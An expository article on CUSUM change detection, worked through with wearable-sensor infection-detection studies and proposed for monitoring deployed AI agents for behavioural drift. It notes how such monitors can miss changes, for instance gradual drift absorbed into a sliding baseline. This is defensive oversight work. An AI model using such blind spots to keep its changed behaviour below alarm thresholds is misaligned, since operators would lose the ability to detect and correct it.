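# Using CUSUM Change Detection, as Applied to Wearable Sensors, to Monitor AI Agents for Behavioural Drift

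## CUSUM and the question of agent drift

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a statistical procedure for detecting a change in a stream of measurements. It adds up small deviations from a baseline, resets the total to zero whenever it would turn negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. Researchers have since applied it to data from smartwatches and other wearable sensors to detect when a wearer's body has left its usual state.

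The question is whether CUSUM, applied to a record of an AI agent's actions, can show that the agent no longer behaves as it did when it was tested and approved. Only the procedure carries over from wearable sensors, because findings about human bodies don't help set an alarm for an agent. Both uses involve a record of normal behaviour, a stream of new measurements, and an operator who wants early warning of a lasting change without an alarm at every harmless fluctuation.

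### How an agent's behaviour can move

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps, using a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) to choose each one. It might search a folder, run some code, read the result and then write an email. The telemetry from each step includes the output text, the tools called, their results, any errors and sometimes the probabilities that the model gave to its own words. The agent's validated profile is the behaviour that testers measured when they approved it, which might be an average of six tool calls per task with a standard deviation of two. Agent drift is a lasting departure from that profile, whether sudden or gradual. Drift need not be harmful. An agent that starts finishing its tasks in four calls has drifted, but it may well have improved.

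An agent's measurements can shift for several reasons. A supplier may replace the underlying model with a new version. The operator may rewrite the agent's standing instructions (its prompt) or connect a new tool. If the agent keeps notes between tasks, this memory accumulates and affects its later work. The users may also change. If a sales team takes over an agent from the accountants, they will send it different tasks, and the measurements will shift even though nobody has changed the agent. CUSUM cannot distinguish this last case from the others because it uses only the measurements.

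Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, adds the documents a system retrieves and its refusal policy to the list of things that can shift. The article is an argument addressed to statisticians and includes no experiment. Xie proposes scoring each interaction on something that matters, such as safety or task success, estimating how the score behaves in normal operation, and applying a rule for detecting persistent departures. CUSUM is the classical rule of that kind.

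*Agent Drift* (2026), a paper on systems of several cooperating agents, uses the term more narrowly, for behaviour that gets worse over long interactions. It offers three explanations. First, old material fills the context window (the text that the model can take into account at once) and dilutes what is relevant. Second, the agent meets inputs that look less and less like its training data. Third, the agent's outputs return as inputs, through shared memory or the conversation history, so one needlessly long answer sets a precedent for more. All three would work gradually, whereas the theory of CUSUM is about abrupt changes, such as the arrival of a new model version.

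### From a likelihood ratio to a running total

Suppose that observations come from a distribution with density f0 before a moment called the change-point, and from one with density f1 afterwards. For each observation x, the log-likelihood ratio, log f1(x)/f0(x), measures on a log scale how much more probable x is after the change than before it. A positive value is evidence that the change has happened, and a negative value is evidence against it.

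Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of the field, build the procedure on one property of this ratio: its average is negative while the data come from f0 and positive once they come from f1. The average after the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

D(f1‖f0) = ∫ f1(x) log [f1(x)/f0(x)] dx

It measures how much evidence one observation provides on average. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and it grows as they become easier to tell apart.

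A plain sum of log-likelihood ratios therefore falls before the change and rises after it. The trouble is that after a thousand normal observations the sum lies far below zero, and the new evidence would first have to cancel all of the old. Page's recursion removes the old evidence by never letting the total go negative:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + log f1(x)/f0(x)), with S(0) = 0

where x is the observation at time t. The alarm comes the first time S(t) reaches the threshold. Xie and colleagues point out that S(t) equals the largest sum of evidence that any possible change-point up to now would give. The procedure thus searches over every starting moment, while the computer has to store a single number.

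The usual textbook case is a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation 1, whose mean moves from 0 to 1. The logarithm of each density is a constant minus half the squared distance from the mean. The constants cancel, which leaves

log f1(x)/f0(x) = x²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = x − 0.5

So each step adds the observation and takes away a half. The average increment is −0.5 before the change and +0.5 after it, and the KL divergence is 0.5. Liu, Zhang and Xie (2017), in *Distributed Change Detection via Average Consensus over Networks*, give the general form, which for a shift of size δ is δx − δ²/2, or δ(x − δ/2). Dividing by δ only rescales the total, and produces the version that most practitioners use. It runs two totals, one for rises and one for falls:

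C⁺(t) = max(0, C⁺(t−1) + x − k)

C⁻(t) = max(0, C⁻(t−1) − x − k)

Here x is the distance from the baseline mean in standard deviations. The allowance k is subtracted at each step so that ordinary noise does not accumulate, and the best choice is half the shift one wants to catch. The detector raises an alarm when either total passes the threshold h. For the agent that averages six tool calls per task with a standard deviation of two, k = 0.5 means that C⁺ grows only when a task takes more than seven calls.

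### A series worked by hand

*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a lecture course at the University of the Aegean, gives a simulated series whose mean rises after the tenth value. Each value is the standardised average of five draws, so the shift of 0.2 in the draws raises the mean of the series by about 0.45 standardised units. Here are the first thirteen values with k = 0.5 and h = 4.

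| t | x | x − 0.5 | C⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.79 |
| 3 | −0.13 | −0.63 | 0.16 |
| 4 | −0.94 | −1.44 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.91 | −1.41 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.13 | −0.37 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 11 | 2.09 | 1.59 | 2.49 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 2.98 |
| 13 | 2.90 | 2.40 | 5.38 |

The high first value raises the total to 0.84, and the next three observations bring it back to zero. The total starts to climb at the ninth observation and passes 4 at the thirteenth, the third after the change. Bourazas's settings, k = 0.25 and h = 5.597, give an alarm at the same point. The observation after the last zero estimates when the change began. Here that is the ninth, which is two observations too early.

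This detection was faster than average because the values after the change happened to run high. With these settings, CUSUM takes about 32 observations on average to detect a shift of 0.45.

### False alarms and detection delay

That average comes from the standard measure of such a chart, the average run length (ARL), which is the average number of observations until an alarm. When nothing has changed, the ARL is the average time to a false alarm and should be long. The detection delay, the number of observations between a change and the alarm, should be short. A higher threshold lengthens both. Xie and colleagues show this trade-off on a simulated series whose mean rises by only 0.1 at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, in log-likelihood units, the alarm came 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have given a false alarm at observation 112.

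Exact values of the ARL need simulation or numerical work, so many people use an approximation that David Siegmund published in 1985. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, state it for C⁺ as

ARL ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), with Δ = δ − k and b = h + 1.166

The shift δ is zero when nothing has changed, and Δ is the average step of the total before any reset. The constant 1.166 allows for the total jumping past its limits instead of landing exactly on them. If Δ is zero, the ARL is b².

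With k = 0.5 and h = 4, b is 5.166. If nothing has changed, Δ is −0.5 and the formula gives (e^5.166 − 5.166 − 1)/0.5, or about 338 observations between false alarms. After a shift of one standard deviation, Δ is +0.5 and the formula gives (e^−5.166 + 5.166 − 1)/0.5, or a delay of about 8.3 observations. The results for other thresholds are as follows.

| h | Between false alarms, one-sided | Between false alarms, two-sided | Delay for a shift of one standard deviation |
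|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 | 59 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 338 | 169 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 938 | 469 | 10.3 |
| 6 | 2,573 | 1,286 | 12.3 |

The two-sided figures are half the one-sided ones because the false alarm rates of the two sides add up. The approximation is good in this range. Bourazas's table of thresholds lists h = 5.071 for an ARL of 1,000 with k = 0.5, and Siegmund's formula gives an ARL of 1,008 for the same h and k.

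The table shows most of the practical case for CUSUM. Raising the threshold by one unit delays detection by two observations and makes false alarms nearly three times as rare. For an agent that completes 50 tasks a day, with one score per task, a one-sided chart at h = 5 would produce a false alarm about every 19 days. It would detect a true shift of one standard deviation after about ten tasks, or a fifth of a day's work. But a company with a thousand such agents would get about 53 false alarms a day and would have to raise the threshold.

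These delays hold for the size of shift that k was chosen for. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, the chart takes about 3 observations to detect a shift of two standard deviations, 27 for half a standard deviation, and 77 for a quarter. Other kinds of change also affect the total. In an example by Bourazas, a one-sided chart with an ARL of 200 raises an alarm after about 15 observations when the standard deviation doubles and the mean stays the same. An agent that has become more erratic could therefore set off a chart intended to monitor its average, so an alarm alone does not identify what changed. A small shift in the wrong direction delays the alarm. In the same example, the upward chart takes about 970 observations to raise an alarm when the mean falls by a quarter of a standard deviation, which is why C⁻ is run as well.

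### Judging each point alone

The older tool for this work is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart invented at Bell Labs in the 1920s. A Shewhart chart compares each observation with a fixed limit, usually three standard deviations from the mean, and ignores earlier ones. No value in the series above reaches 3, so such a chart would not have signalled a change.

For a fair comparison, the two charts need the same rate of false alarms. A one-sided Shewhart chart with its limit at 2.75 standard deviations has the same ARL of 338 as CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4. After a shift of one standard deviation, each observation has about a 4 percent chance of passing the Shewhart limit, so the average wait is 25 observations, against 8.3 for CUSUM. For a shift of three standard deviations, the Shewhart chart is slightly faster, taking about 1.7 observations against roughly 2 for CUSUM.

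Bourazas shows that a Shewhart chart is a CUSUM with h = 0 and k equal to the limit. Since k should be half the shift of interest, a limit of 3 suits a shift of six standard deviations. People who monitor industrial processes often run both charts, and doing so would make sense for agents too. If an agent that normally makes six tool calls suddenly makes forty, the change is obvious without a running total. CUSUM is useful when the agent starts making seven or eight calls on every task, because no single task looks odd.

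### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

CUSUM began as a sensible heuristic. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, gave the first proof that it is close to the best that anyone can do. Lorden considered every procedure whose average time to a false alarm is at least some number γ, and asked which has the smallest delay in the worst case, over all possible change-points and all possible runs of observations before the change. As γ grows, the smallest achievable delay approaches

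log γ / D(f1‖f0)

in the sense that the ratio of the two tends to one, and Page's procedure achieves it.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains the half of the argument that concerns CUSUM. The argument starts with a simple test that adds up log-likelihood ratios and stops when the sum reaches log γ. If no change ever occurs, the chance that this test ever stops is at most 1/γ. If the change is present from the start, the test takes about log γ / D observations to stop, because each one adds D on average. CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new copy of this test at every observation and raising an alarm as soon as any copy stops, because its recursion computes the largest sum over all starting points. Lorden proved that the average time to a false alarm is then at least γ, while the delay is no longer than that of a single test.

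*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) also shows that a threshold of h in log-likelihood units guarantees an ARL above e^h, whatever the two distributions are. This bound is useful in practice but loose. For h = 4, it is 55 observations, about a sixth of the ARL of 338 in the Gaussian case.

The delay formula is rough too. With D = 0.5, it gives 11.6 observations for an ARL of 338 and 13.7 for an ARL of 938, while Siegmund's approximation gives 8.3 and 10.3. The gap stays at about 3.3 as the ARL grows, so it becomes a smaller proportion of the delay, but it is large at the thresholds people use. The formula is better for seeing how delay scales. For a Gaussian shift, D is δ²/2, so at the same long ARL a shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect, and a shift of 0.1 standard deviations takes about a hundred times as long as a shift of one. No other procedure can avoid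 this scaling with the same data.

*Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) removed the need for γ to be large. It showed that Page's procedure, with a slight modification of the recursion that Xie and colleagues describe, is exactly optimal under Lorden's worst-case measure at every rate of false alarms.

### The conditions behind the proofs

The result holds under conditions that a factory can sometimes meet. Within each period, before and after the change, the observations must be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that none affects the others and all come from the same distribution. The analyst must know f0 and f1. There must be only one change, and it must be abrupt and lasting. Outside these conditions the recursion still runs and produces alarms, but nobody can rely on figures such as 338 and 8.3 without checking them.

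An agent's telemetry fits the independence assumption poorly, because each step starts from the results of earlier steps and memory connects one task to the next. This kind of positive correlation can make false alarms several times as frequent. Xie therefore treats a deployed system as a dependent process and suggests looking for a change in how the score behaves given what came before it.

Testers can only estimate f0 from a limited number of trial runs, and hardly anyone can write down f1, the distribution for an agent that has drifted in some way not yet seen. Banerjee, Allsop and colleagues (2018) warn in *Sequential Detection of Regime Changes in Neural Data* that CUSUM with estimated densities is no longer optimal and may fail to detect changes accurately. They also offer a method that doesn't need f1. It takes a summary of the data whose baseline mean is known and which should rise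 if something goes wrong, subtracts that mean and the smallest rise worth detecting, and adds the remainder to a running total. They tested this on brain recordings from a mouse learning to associate a cue with a shock given to another mouse. Using the first five trials as the baseline, they detected the change in the firing of its neurons. The same method would work with an agent's error rate or the length of its answers, provided the drift changes the chosen summary.

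The requirement of a single abrupt change suits a switch to a new model version but is poorly suited to the gradual effects of accumulating memory. If an agent's score rises by a hundredth of a standard deviation per task and k = 0.5, the average increment stays negative for the first fifty tasks, so any alarm in that time would be due more to noise than to drift. A disturbance that lasts only a few tasks can also be missed if it ends before the cumulative sum reaches the threshold h.

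## Infection detection from a smartwatch

An infection usually raises a person's resting heart rate, often before they feel ill. In 2020, a Stanford University team led by Michael Snyder and Xiao Li looked for this rise in the records of people who had worn a Fitbit watch through a COVID-19 infection. The rises the team found were typically about seven beats per minute and began about three days before symptoms. CUSUM is well suited to detecting lasting, moderate shifts like these, so the team built a detector, named CuSum, to catch them as they happen. The detector is a one-sided CUSUM that takes almost all its settings from the wearer's past data.

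### From heartbeats to an alarm

The detector uses only the heart rates recorded while the wearer takes no steps, reduced to one value per hour. Because heart rate follows a daily rhythm, a value that is normal at four in the afternoon may be high at four in the morning. The detector therefore compares each value with the wearer's average for that hour of the day over the previous 28 days, and divides the difference by its standard deviation to get a residual. Page's recursion then subtracts an allowance k from each residual and adds the result to a running total W.

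The 28-day window slides forward, so the baseline always reflects the wearer's recent data. A single limit for everyone would miss a rise in a person with a slow pulse and give constant alarms for a person with a fast one. The review *Artificial intelligence in infection surveillance* reports that heart rates standardised against each wearer's baseline predict influenza-like illness better than fixed thresholds do. The same reasoning favours a separate baseline for each agent over one limit for a whole fleet.

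The allowance k is half the 90 percent quantile of the baseline residuals, the value that only a tenth of them exceed. For normally distributed residuals, the quantile is 1.28, so k is 0.64. The best allowance is half the shift to be detected, so this setting suits an illness that raises the average hourly residual to a level that only one in ten baseline hours reached.

Suppose a wearer's hourly values have a standard deviation of five beats per minute. An infection that adds seven beats raises the average residual to 1.4, so W rises by about 0.76 an hour, or 18 in a day. Two stressful hours at 15 beats above normal add 4.7 to W, which then falls by an average of 0.64 an hour and returns to zero within about eight hours.

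The detector compares W with its values during the baseline period, rather than with a fixed threshold h, and gives an initial alarm when fewer than 1 percent of those values were as high as the current one. A complete baseline of 28 days has 672 hourly values, so at most six can be that high. The detector withdraws the alarm if W stops rising within 24 hours or returns to zero within 48. In the example, the two stressful hours might cause an initial alarm, but the detector would soon withdraw it, while the alarm for the infection would stand. This check means waiting a day before relying on an alarm.

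### What the 1 percent level means

The threshold comes from the wearer's own W values, not from i.i.d. theory. Neighbouring hours of heart rate are correlated, which makes W climb higher in ordinary life than it would with independent data. The empirical threshold rises accordingly, so there is no need to model the correlation.

But because the 1 percent is a share of hours, it is a poor guide to how often false alarms will occur. If the next 28 days resemble the last, W will spend about seven hours above the threshold. Those hours could all fall on one evening and produce one alarm, or fall on seven different days and produce seven. For independent, normally distributed residuals, the approximations behind Siegmund's formula give a threshold near 3 and an average of about 250 hours, or ten days, between initial alarms. For real heart rates, the team had to run the detector and count the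 alarms.

A month is also a short record for setting a threshold. Its seven highest hours may all come from one feverish night, which would then determine how large the next rise must be to cause an alarm.

### Results on past infections

The team recruited 5,262 people, but only 24 of them had a COVID-19 infection with a known first day of symptoms and at least 28 days of Fitbit data before it. In the published results, 15 of the 24, or 63 percent, had an alarm on or before that day, according to *Smartwatch data help detect COVID-19*, a commentary by Zhu, Watkinson and Clifton (2020) in the same journal, *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. The count was 16 in an early draft. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 79 percent.

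The draft also compares CuSum with a method that searched each complete record afterwards. The two agreed in 15 people, either because their dates were less than a day apart or because both missed the infection. CuSum was earlier in three people and later in four, and it missed two infections that the other method found. Working in real time therefore seems to have made detection only slightly worse.

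Ten of the 24 people had alarms unrelated to COVID-19 before their infection, at rates of 0.35 to 1 a month, or one every one to three months. Most people would probably tolerate that from a watch. It is hard to say how many of these alarms were false, because nobody tested the wearers for other illnesses at the time.

Zhu and colleagues point out that any detector of this kind is difficult to score because it produces a long series of alerts for each person, which are not independent and may not coincide with the illness. The analyst has to choose a window around the first symptoms and count any alert inside it as a success. Zhu and colleagues also warn that settings chosen on such a small dataset may not work as well on new people.

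A reanalysis of the same data illustrates why the detection rate alone is a poor guide. In *Machine learning-based optimization of pre-symptomatic COVID-19 detection through smartwatch*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022) compared several methods of finding outlying hours, though not CuSum, and also ran them on 74 uninfected people. The method that found outliers in the most infected people, 24 of 29, also found more outliers in the uninfected than the two main alternatives that used resting heart rate. One of those alternatives, a classifier trained to recognise a person's normal data, found outliers in 21 of the 29 infected people, and found about a quarter fewer outliers in the uninfected than the first method did.

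### A simpler rule that uses only the night

The Stanford group then ran its detectors live in *Real-time alerting system for COVID-19 and other stress events using wearable data* (Alavi, Bogu and colleagues, 2021), which enrolled 3,318 people between November 2020 and July 2021 and sent daily alerts to 2,117 of them. Eighty-four participants had COVID-19 and enough watch data from around the time of infection. Fifty of them had tested positive before enrolling, so the study is only partly prospective, but the results were similar for the other 34.

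Three detectors ran side by side. A revised version of CuSum subtracted a 95 percent quantile taken from the baseline period and reported its status once a day. RHRAD looked for hours with outlying resting heart rates. NightSignal was the only detector whose alerts the participants saw. It averaged resting heart rate between midnight and seven in the morning and compared this average with the median of all the wearer's nights so far. In essence, it gave a red alert when the average was about four beats per minute or more above that median on successive nights.

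| Detector | Infections with an alert by the first symptoms or positive test | Daily alerts outside infections that were correctly green |
|---|---|---|
| CuSum | 29 of 40 (72%) | 83.7% |
| RHRAD | 29 of 42 (69%) | 87.7% |
| NightSignal | 67 of 84 (80%) | 87.7% |

NightSignal has the best figures in both columns, although it keeps no running total and is closer to a Shewhart chart that requires several high points in a row. But the samples differ, because CuSum and RHRAD needed the dense data of a Fitbit, while 35 of NightSignal's 84 cases wore an Apple Watch. Among Fitbit wearers alone, NightSignal detected 77 percent of cases, which narrows its lead over CuSum to the equivalent of two people in 40. CuSum gained no visible advantage from having hourly data, but the numbers are not enough to establish which detector is better.

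The size of the rise is probably part of the reason. Seven beats is large compared with normal night-to-night variation, and a Shewhart chart detects large shifts about as fast as CUSUM does. A rise of two beats that lasted for weeks would be a better test of accumulation, because NightSignal would not flag it on any night.

Alavi and colleagues found that their rule worked substantially better with overnight values than with daily ones. A sleeping person isn't exercising, arguing or drinking coffee, so most of the harmless causes of a fast pulse are absent. This is consistent with CUSUM theory, in which halving the noise doubles the shift in standard deviations and so cuts the number of observations needed to about a quarter. Discarding the daytime hours loses less information than it seems to, since readings from neighbouring hours are largely redundant. An operator could get a similar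 benefit by giving an agent the same few tasks every day and monitoring only those, instead of whatever users send.

Some of the 67 detections were probably coincidences, so the detection rates need a correction for chance. An infection counted as detected if at least one red alert fell in the 21 days up to the first symptoms, or up to the positive test for people without symptoms. Outside infections, 12.3 percent of NightSignal's alerts were red, and they tended to come in runs of about three and a half days. If such runs were spread evenly over people and time, they would overlap about half of all 21-day windows. The paper also reports a lower count of 1.1 to 1.3 red alerts per uninfected person in 21 days, which would reduce the share to about 30 percent. The signal is still real, because infected people averaged 3.4 red alerts in the window and their runs lasted about six days.

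### Later trials

The larger prospective studies since then have used learned models instead of CUSUM, but they still provide evidence on whether alarms from a personal baseline are useful in practice. *Remote early detection of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a wearable-based algorithm* (Zwiers, Brakenhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these, COVID-RED, a randomised trial with 17,825 people in the Netherlands. Participants wore a bracelet at night that measured five quantities, including heart rate, breathing rate and skin temperature. A neural network combined these measurements with reported symptoms. The trial compared this network with a rule that used symptoms alone.

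Over three months, the network gave at least one alert to 128 of the 129 people who became infected in the main analysis, and to 1,777 of the 1,791 who did not. In a small subgroup with daily data, it raised an alert on 50 to 62 percent of the days without infection. Among infected participants, the median first alert came seven days before the positive test, against zero days for the symptom rule. But the timing analysis covered only the week before the test, so deciding alerts by a daily coin toss would have put the median first alert six or seven days ahead. Zwiers and colleagues acknowledge that the frequent false alerts contributed to the early detection. They had set the threshold low to catch infections without symptoms.

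*COVID-19 Early Detection in Doctors and Healthcare Workers (CEDiD) study* (2025) found no significant difference in heart rate between the week before a positive test and the week after it. This is weak evidence against the method because only eight infected people had heart-rate data for both weeks. Also, if heart rate rises before the test, as the Stanford results suggest, the week before it is a poor baseline.

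In *Early Detection of Infectious Diseases Using Wearable Sensor Data*, López-Vizcaíno (2026) retrospectively analysed Fitbit records from 435 people and found that deviations from a personal baseline predicted infections much better than the raw measurements did. The best configuration gave warning about 5.5 days before diagnosis. An optional rule requires an alarm to persist for two days, which serves the same purpose as the confirmation step in CuSum.

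McGill University's *Montreal researchers use AI and wearable sensors to detect inflammation* describes a cleaner design, in which the researchers knew the change-point exactly. They gave 55 healthy adults a live, weakened influenza vaccine and monitored them from a week before it to five days after. Blood tests showed who had developed inflammation, and the researchers' model detected close to 90 percent of those cases. The equivalent test for an agent is to change its model or prompt deliberately and measure how long the alarm takes to go off.

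### Gaps and contaminated baselines

All these detectors work only while people wear the device, and people often stop when they fall ill. In the first Stanford study, five participants had no measurements at or shortly after the time of infection. Gaps caused by illness harm detection more than random gaps because they remove data from the period the detector is meant to identify.

Gaur, Temple and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Monitoring of Heart Rate Variability in Free-Living Conditions Using Wearable Sensors*, measured the gaps in smartwatch data. They gave watches to 59 people for eight months. The median participant supplied data 70 percent of the time, and data good enough to analyse only 48 percent of the time. Participants reported 21 cases of influenza or COVID-19, but the watch had recorded data during only nine of them. The risk score rose in six of those nine, so the detector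 did reasonably well when it had data. Of the 15 illnesses it missed, 12 occurred when the watch had recorded no data.

A detector also needs a rule for handling missing data. The first CuSum dropped missing hours. The live version restarted after more than 14 consecutive days without data and had to collect a new baseline before it could give alarms again. NightSignal fills in a single missing night with the average of the nights on either side. It can start after seven nights, because for more than 80 percent of participants the median over one week was close to the median over three months.

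For the remaining wearers, the difficulty is the baseline. In *Early Detection of COVID-19 at Scale Using Wearables*, the Stanford researchers say that their method relied heavily on having enough stable data from before the infection. Their retrospective methods missed the infection in six people. Three of the six had a lung disease and often needed medication, and their heart rates normally varied so much that the infection did not stand out.

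A sliding window also includes days of illness in the baseline, which makes later infections harder to detect. If the wearer from the earlier example, whose standard deviation is five beats, had a heart rate seven beats too high on ten of the last 28 days, the baseline average would be 2.5 beats too high and the standard deviation would grow to about six. A second infection of the same size would then produce an average residual of 0.75, compared with 1.4 for the first. After the allowance, W would gain only about 0.1 an hour, so the detector would barely respond until the illness left the window. A slow enough change can also enter the baseline without ever causing an alarm.

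Gaur and colleagues avoid part of this problem by excluding from the baseline any data their detector has flagged as abnormal. They also leave at least 24 hours between the baseline and the current data. The exclusion helps only with episodes the detector flagged. It is also hard to know when to trust the data again. *Wearable Data Shows Recovery Gaps After COVID-19, Flu, Strep* (Moreno, 2026) reports on a study in which patients often returned to normal activity well before their bodies returned to baseline. A detector that began a new baseline on the day the patient felt better would treat part of the illness as normal.

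### What set off the alarms

CuSum detects a rise in resting heart rate, which can have many causes. Participants in the live Stanford study linked their red alerts to stress, intense exercise, alcohol, travel and stays at altitude. Vaccination often caused alerts too, mostly on the first or second night after the injection. Red alerts were 1.4 times as frequent over the winter holidays as in the rest of the year. One participant's alerts turned out to come from a bacterial infection, *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, rather than COVID-19.

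Esmaeilpour, Natarajan and colleagues (2024) followed up alarms more systematically in *Detection of Common Respiratory Infections, Including COVID-19, Using Consumer Wearable Devices*. They monitored 470 health care workers in New York with a neural network that used heart rate, heart rate variability and breathing rate during sleep. They asked anyone who received an alert to take a laboratory test for a range of respiratory viruses and fill in a questionnaire about the previous day. The network gave 665 alerts, and participants completed the questionnaire after 569 of them.

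| Event associated with the alert | Share of 569 alerts |
|---|---|
| Stress | 16.0% |
| Poor sleep | 13.7% |
| Confirmed respiratory infection | 11.1% |
| Unusually intense exercise | 9.7% |
| Other illness or medical cause, including vaccination | 4.9% |
| Alcohol | 4.4% |
| Pain | 2.3% |
| Caffeine | 1.6% |
| No reason found | 36.4% |

The table probably overstates how well the alerts are explained. Participants answered these questions only after an alert, so nobody knows how many would have reported stress or poor sleep on an ordinary day. Esmaeilpour and colleagues recommend a daily questionnaire for this reason.

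The detector was quite accurate by the usual measures. It gave an alert before 28 of the 31 laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 infections, and only about 2 percent of its daily predictions were false alarms. (The first figure overstates its sensitivity, because people who received no alert had less reason to take a test.) Yet only 63 of the 665 alerts, or 9 percent, came with any confirmed respiratory infection. With more than 27,000 daily predictions, a false alarm rate of 2 percent produces about 600 false alarms, far more than the number of infections. The operator of an agent that seldom drifts would have the same problem.

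Raising the threshold would remove some of these alarms, but it would not separate infection from stress, since both raise the heart rate and a strong case of one can look like a mild case of the other. In the likelihood ratio, f1 describes a faster pulse, which several causes can produce. Duration helps a little, because runs of red alerts lasted 6.2 days on average in people with COVID-19 and about 3.5 in the others, but by the time the difference is visible the early warning has lost most of its value. In practice, telling the causes apart takes context from the wearer ("I was at a wedding") or a laboratory test.

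The cause of a change in behaviour is easier to investigate in an agent than in a patient, because the operator can look up when the model version, the prompt or the tools changed. The operator can also give the agent its original test tasks again. If it still performs them as it did at approval, a change in what users are asking for becomes the more likely explanation.

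## Several sensors and a learned baseline

CuSum charts one quantity, resting heart rate, but many watches also record sleep, breathing rate and skin temperature. An agent's telemetry has several channels too, such as number of tool calls, error rate and answer length. The best way to combine the channels depends on whether a change affects one channel strongly or many weakly, which the operator seldom knows in advance.

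### Combining the channels

The simplest design is a separate CUSUM chart for each channel. If all the charts share one threshold h, at least one raises an alarm exactly when the largest total passes h, so this rule is called the maximum CUSUM. Its practical advantage is that the alarm shows which channel moved.

The sum CUSUM adds up the totals of all the channels and has its own threshold. If a change raises ten channels by one standard deviation each, then with k = 0.5 each total grows by 0.5 per observation and the sum grows by 5. The drawback is that unchanged channels add noise to the sum. A normal channel's total averages about 0.5, because small runs of high values keep lifting it off zero. Ten normal channels add up to about 5, so the threshold has to be well above that. If only one channel changes, its total has to raise the sum from about 5 to the threshold almost alone.

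In *Sequential detection of a temporary change in multivariate time series*, Watson, Septier and colleagues (2021) compared the two rules in a simulation with ten sensors. They set each rule's threshold to give an ARL of 30,000, then raised the mean of some sensors by about half a standard deviation. The maximum detected the change faster when one or two sensors changed, and the sum was faster when three or more did.

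The theoretical case for the sum, like Lorden's result, applies in the limit of a very long ARL. *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (2014) reports that the statistician Mei, who proposed the sum, proved that it is asymptotically optimal whichever sensors change, provided that the sensors are independent and their distributions are known. At an ARL of 30,000 observations, the noise from eight or nine unchanged sensors still matters.

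There are several compromises. Mei later suggested adding only the largest few totals. Watson and colleagues use only the totals that reach a certain fraction of the largest one at that moment, which in their tests detected changes faster than a fixed cut-off. *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (2012) starts from a guess at the share of sensors a change will affect. Its formula gives little weight to sensors with weak evidence and nearly full weight to those with strong evidence.

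All these rules work best if the channels change together. Watson and colleagues handle changes that reach the sensors one after another, as when a cloud of pollutant drifts across a field, by replacing each total with the highest value it has reached so far. Evidence from a sensor then still counts after the sensor returns to normal, but so does old noise, because these values never fall until someone restarts the detector.

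### A joint statistic

Adding up totals ignores the relationships between channels, which can carry most of the evidence. Martin, Brook and colleagues (2026), in *Variance component score test for multivariate change point detection*, discuss two methods that use them. Hotelling's T² measures how far one day's observations lie from the baseline, allowing for correlation, and is in effect a Shewhart chart for several channels. Crosier's multivariate CUSUM, from 1988, accumulates the deviations in a vector S:

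S(t) = [S(t−1) + y] × max(0, 1 − a/L)

Here y is the vector of deviations from the baseline means, and L is the length of S(t−1) + y. The length of a vector v is √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where Σ is the baseline covariance matrix, which holds the channels' variances and covariances. The constant a is the allowance, which shortens the vector at every step. An alarm is raised when the length of S exceeds a set threshold.

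Suppose an agent's tool calls and running time have a correlation of 0.9. If the calls rise by one standard deviation and the time falls by one, the length of the shift is 4.5, although neither channel moved far by itself. If both rise by one standard deviation, the length is only 1.03, because the second channel adds almost no information.

*Doubly-Online Changepoint Detection for Monitoring Health Status During Sports Activities* (Stival, Bernardi and Dellaportas, 2023) gives a real example of this, though with a different kind of detector. It analyses 85 ten-minute warm-ups by one well-trained runner, with heart rate and speed recorded every second. The model estimates the probability that a warm-up differs from those since the last change-point. It found 39 change-points, 12 of which were not detected when heart rate and speed were modelled separately. In one flagged warm-up, the runner's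 heart rate was higher than before at a similar speed.

Nobody knows how many of the 39 detected changes were changes in the athlete. Twenty-four of them began a segment that lasted only one warm-up, and Stival and colleagues attribute some of these to a probable device fault. Their simulations are better evidence. In them, the joint model gave far fewer false detections than two separate models when changes affected both variables, but it could miss more changes when they could affect just one.

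The joint statistic also needs more data, because the analyst has to estimate Σ, which contains 55 variances and covariances for 10 channels and 1,275 for 50. Martin and colleagues, who want to use phone data to detect changes in psychiatric patients, note that CUSUM loses power as the number of channels grows. In simulations with 50 channels and 30 to 90 days of data, their own test, which treats the shifts as random and estimates only their overall spread, had higher power in most settings. Treating the channels as independent reduces the data needed, but it greatly reduced the test's power when the simulated channels were correlated.

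### The cost of more channels

Every extra chart adds false alarms. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a one-sided chart has an ARL of 938. Ten such charts on independent channels produce a false alarm about every 94 observations.

A higher threshold solves this at a moderate price. The ARL grows roughly as e^(2kh), so with k = 0.5 a tenfold increase requires h to rise by about ln 10, or 2.3. For other distributions, Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, set the threshold from the guaranteed minimum ARL of e^h, and a tenfold increase in that minimum takes the same 2.3 in log-likelihood units. Siegmund's approximation gives these figures for the maximum rule:

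| Independent channels | Observations between false alarms at h = 5 | h needed to restore 938 | Delay for a shift of one standard deviation in one channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 938 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 94 | 7.3 | 14.9 |
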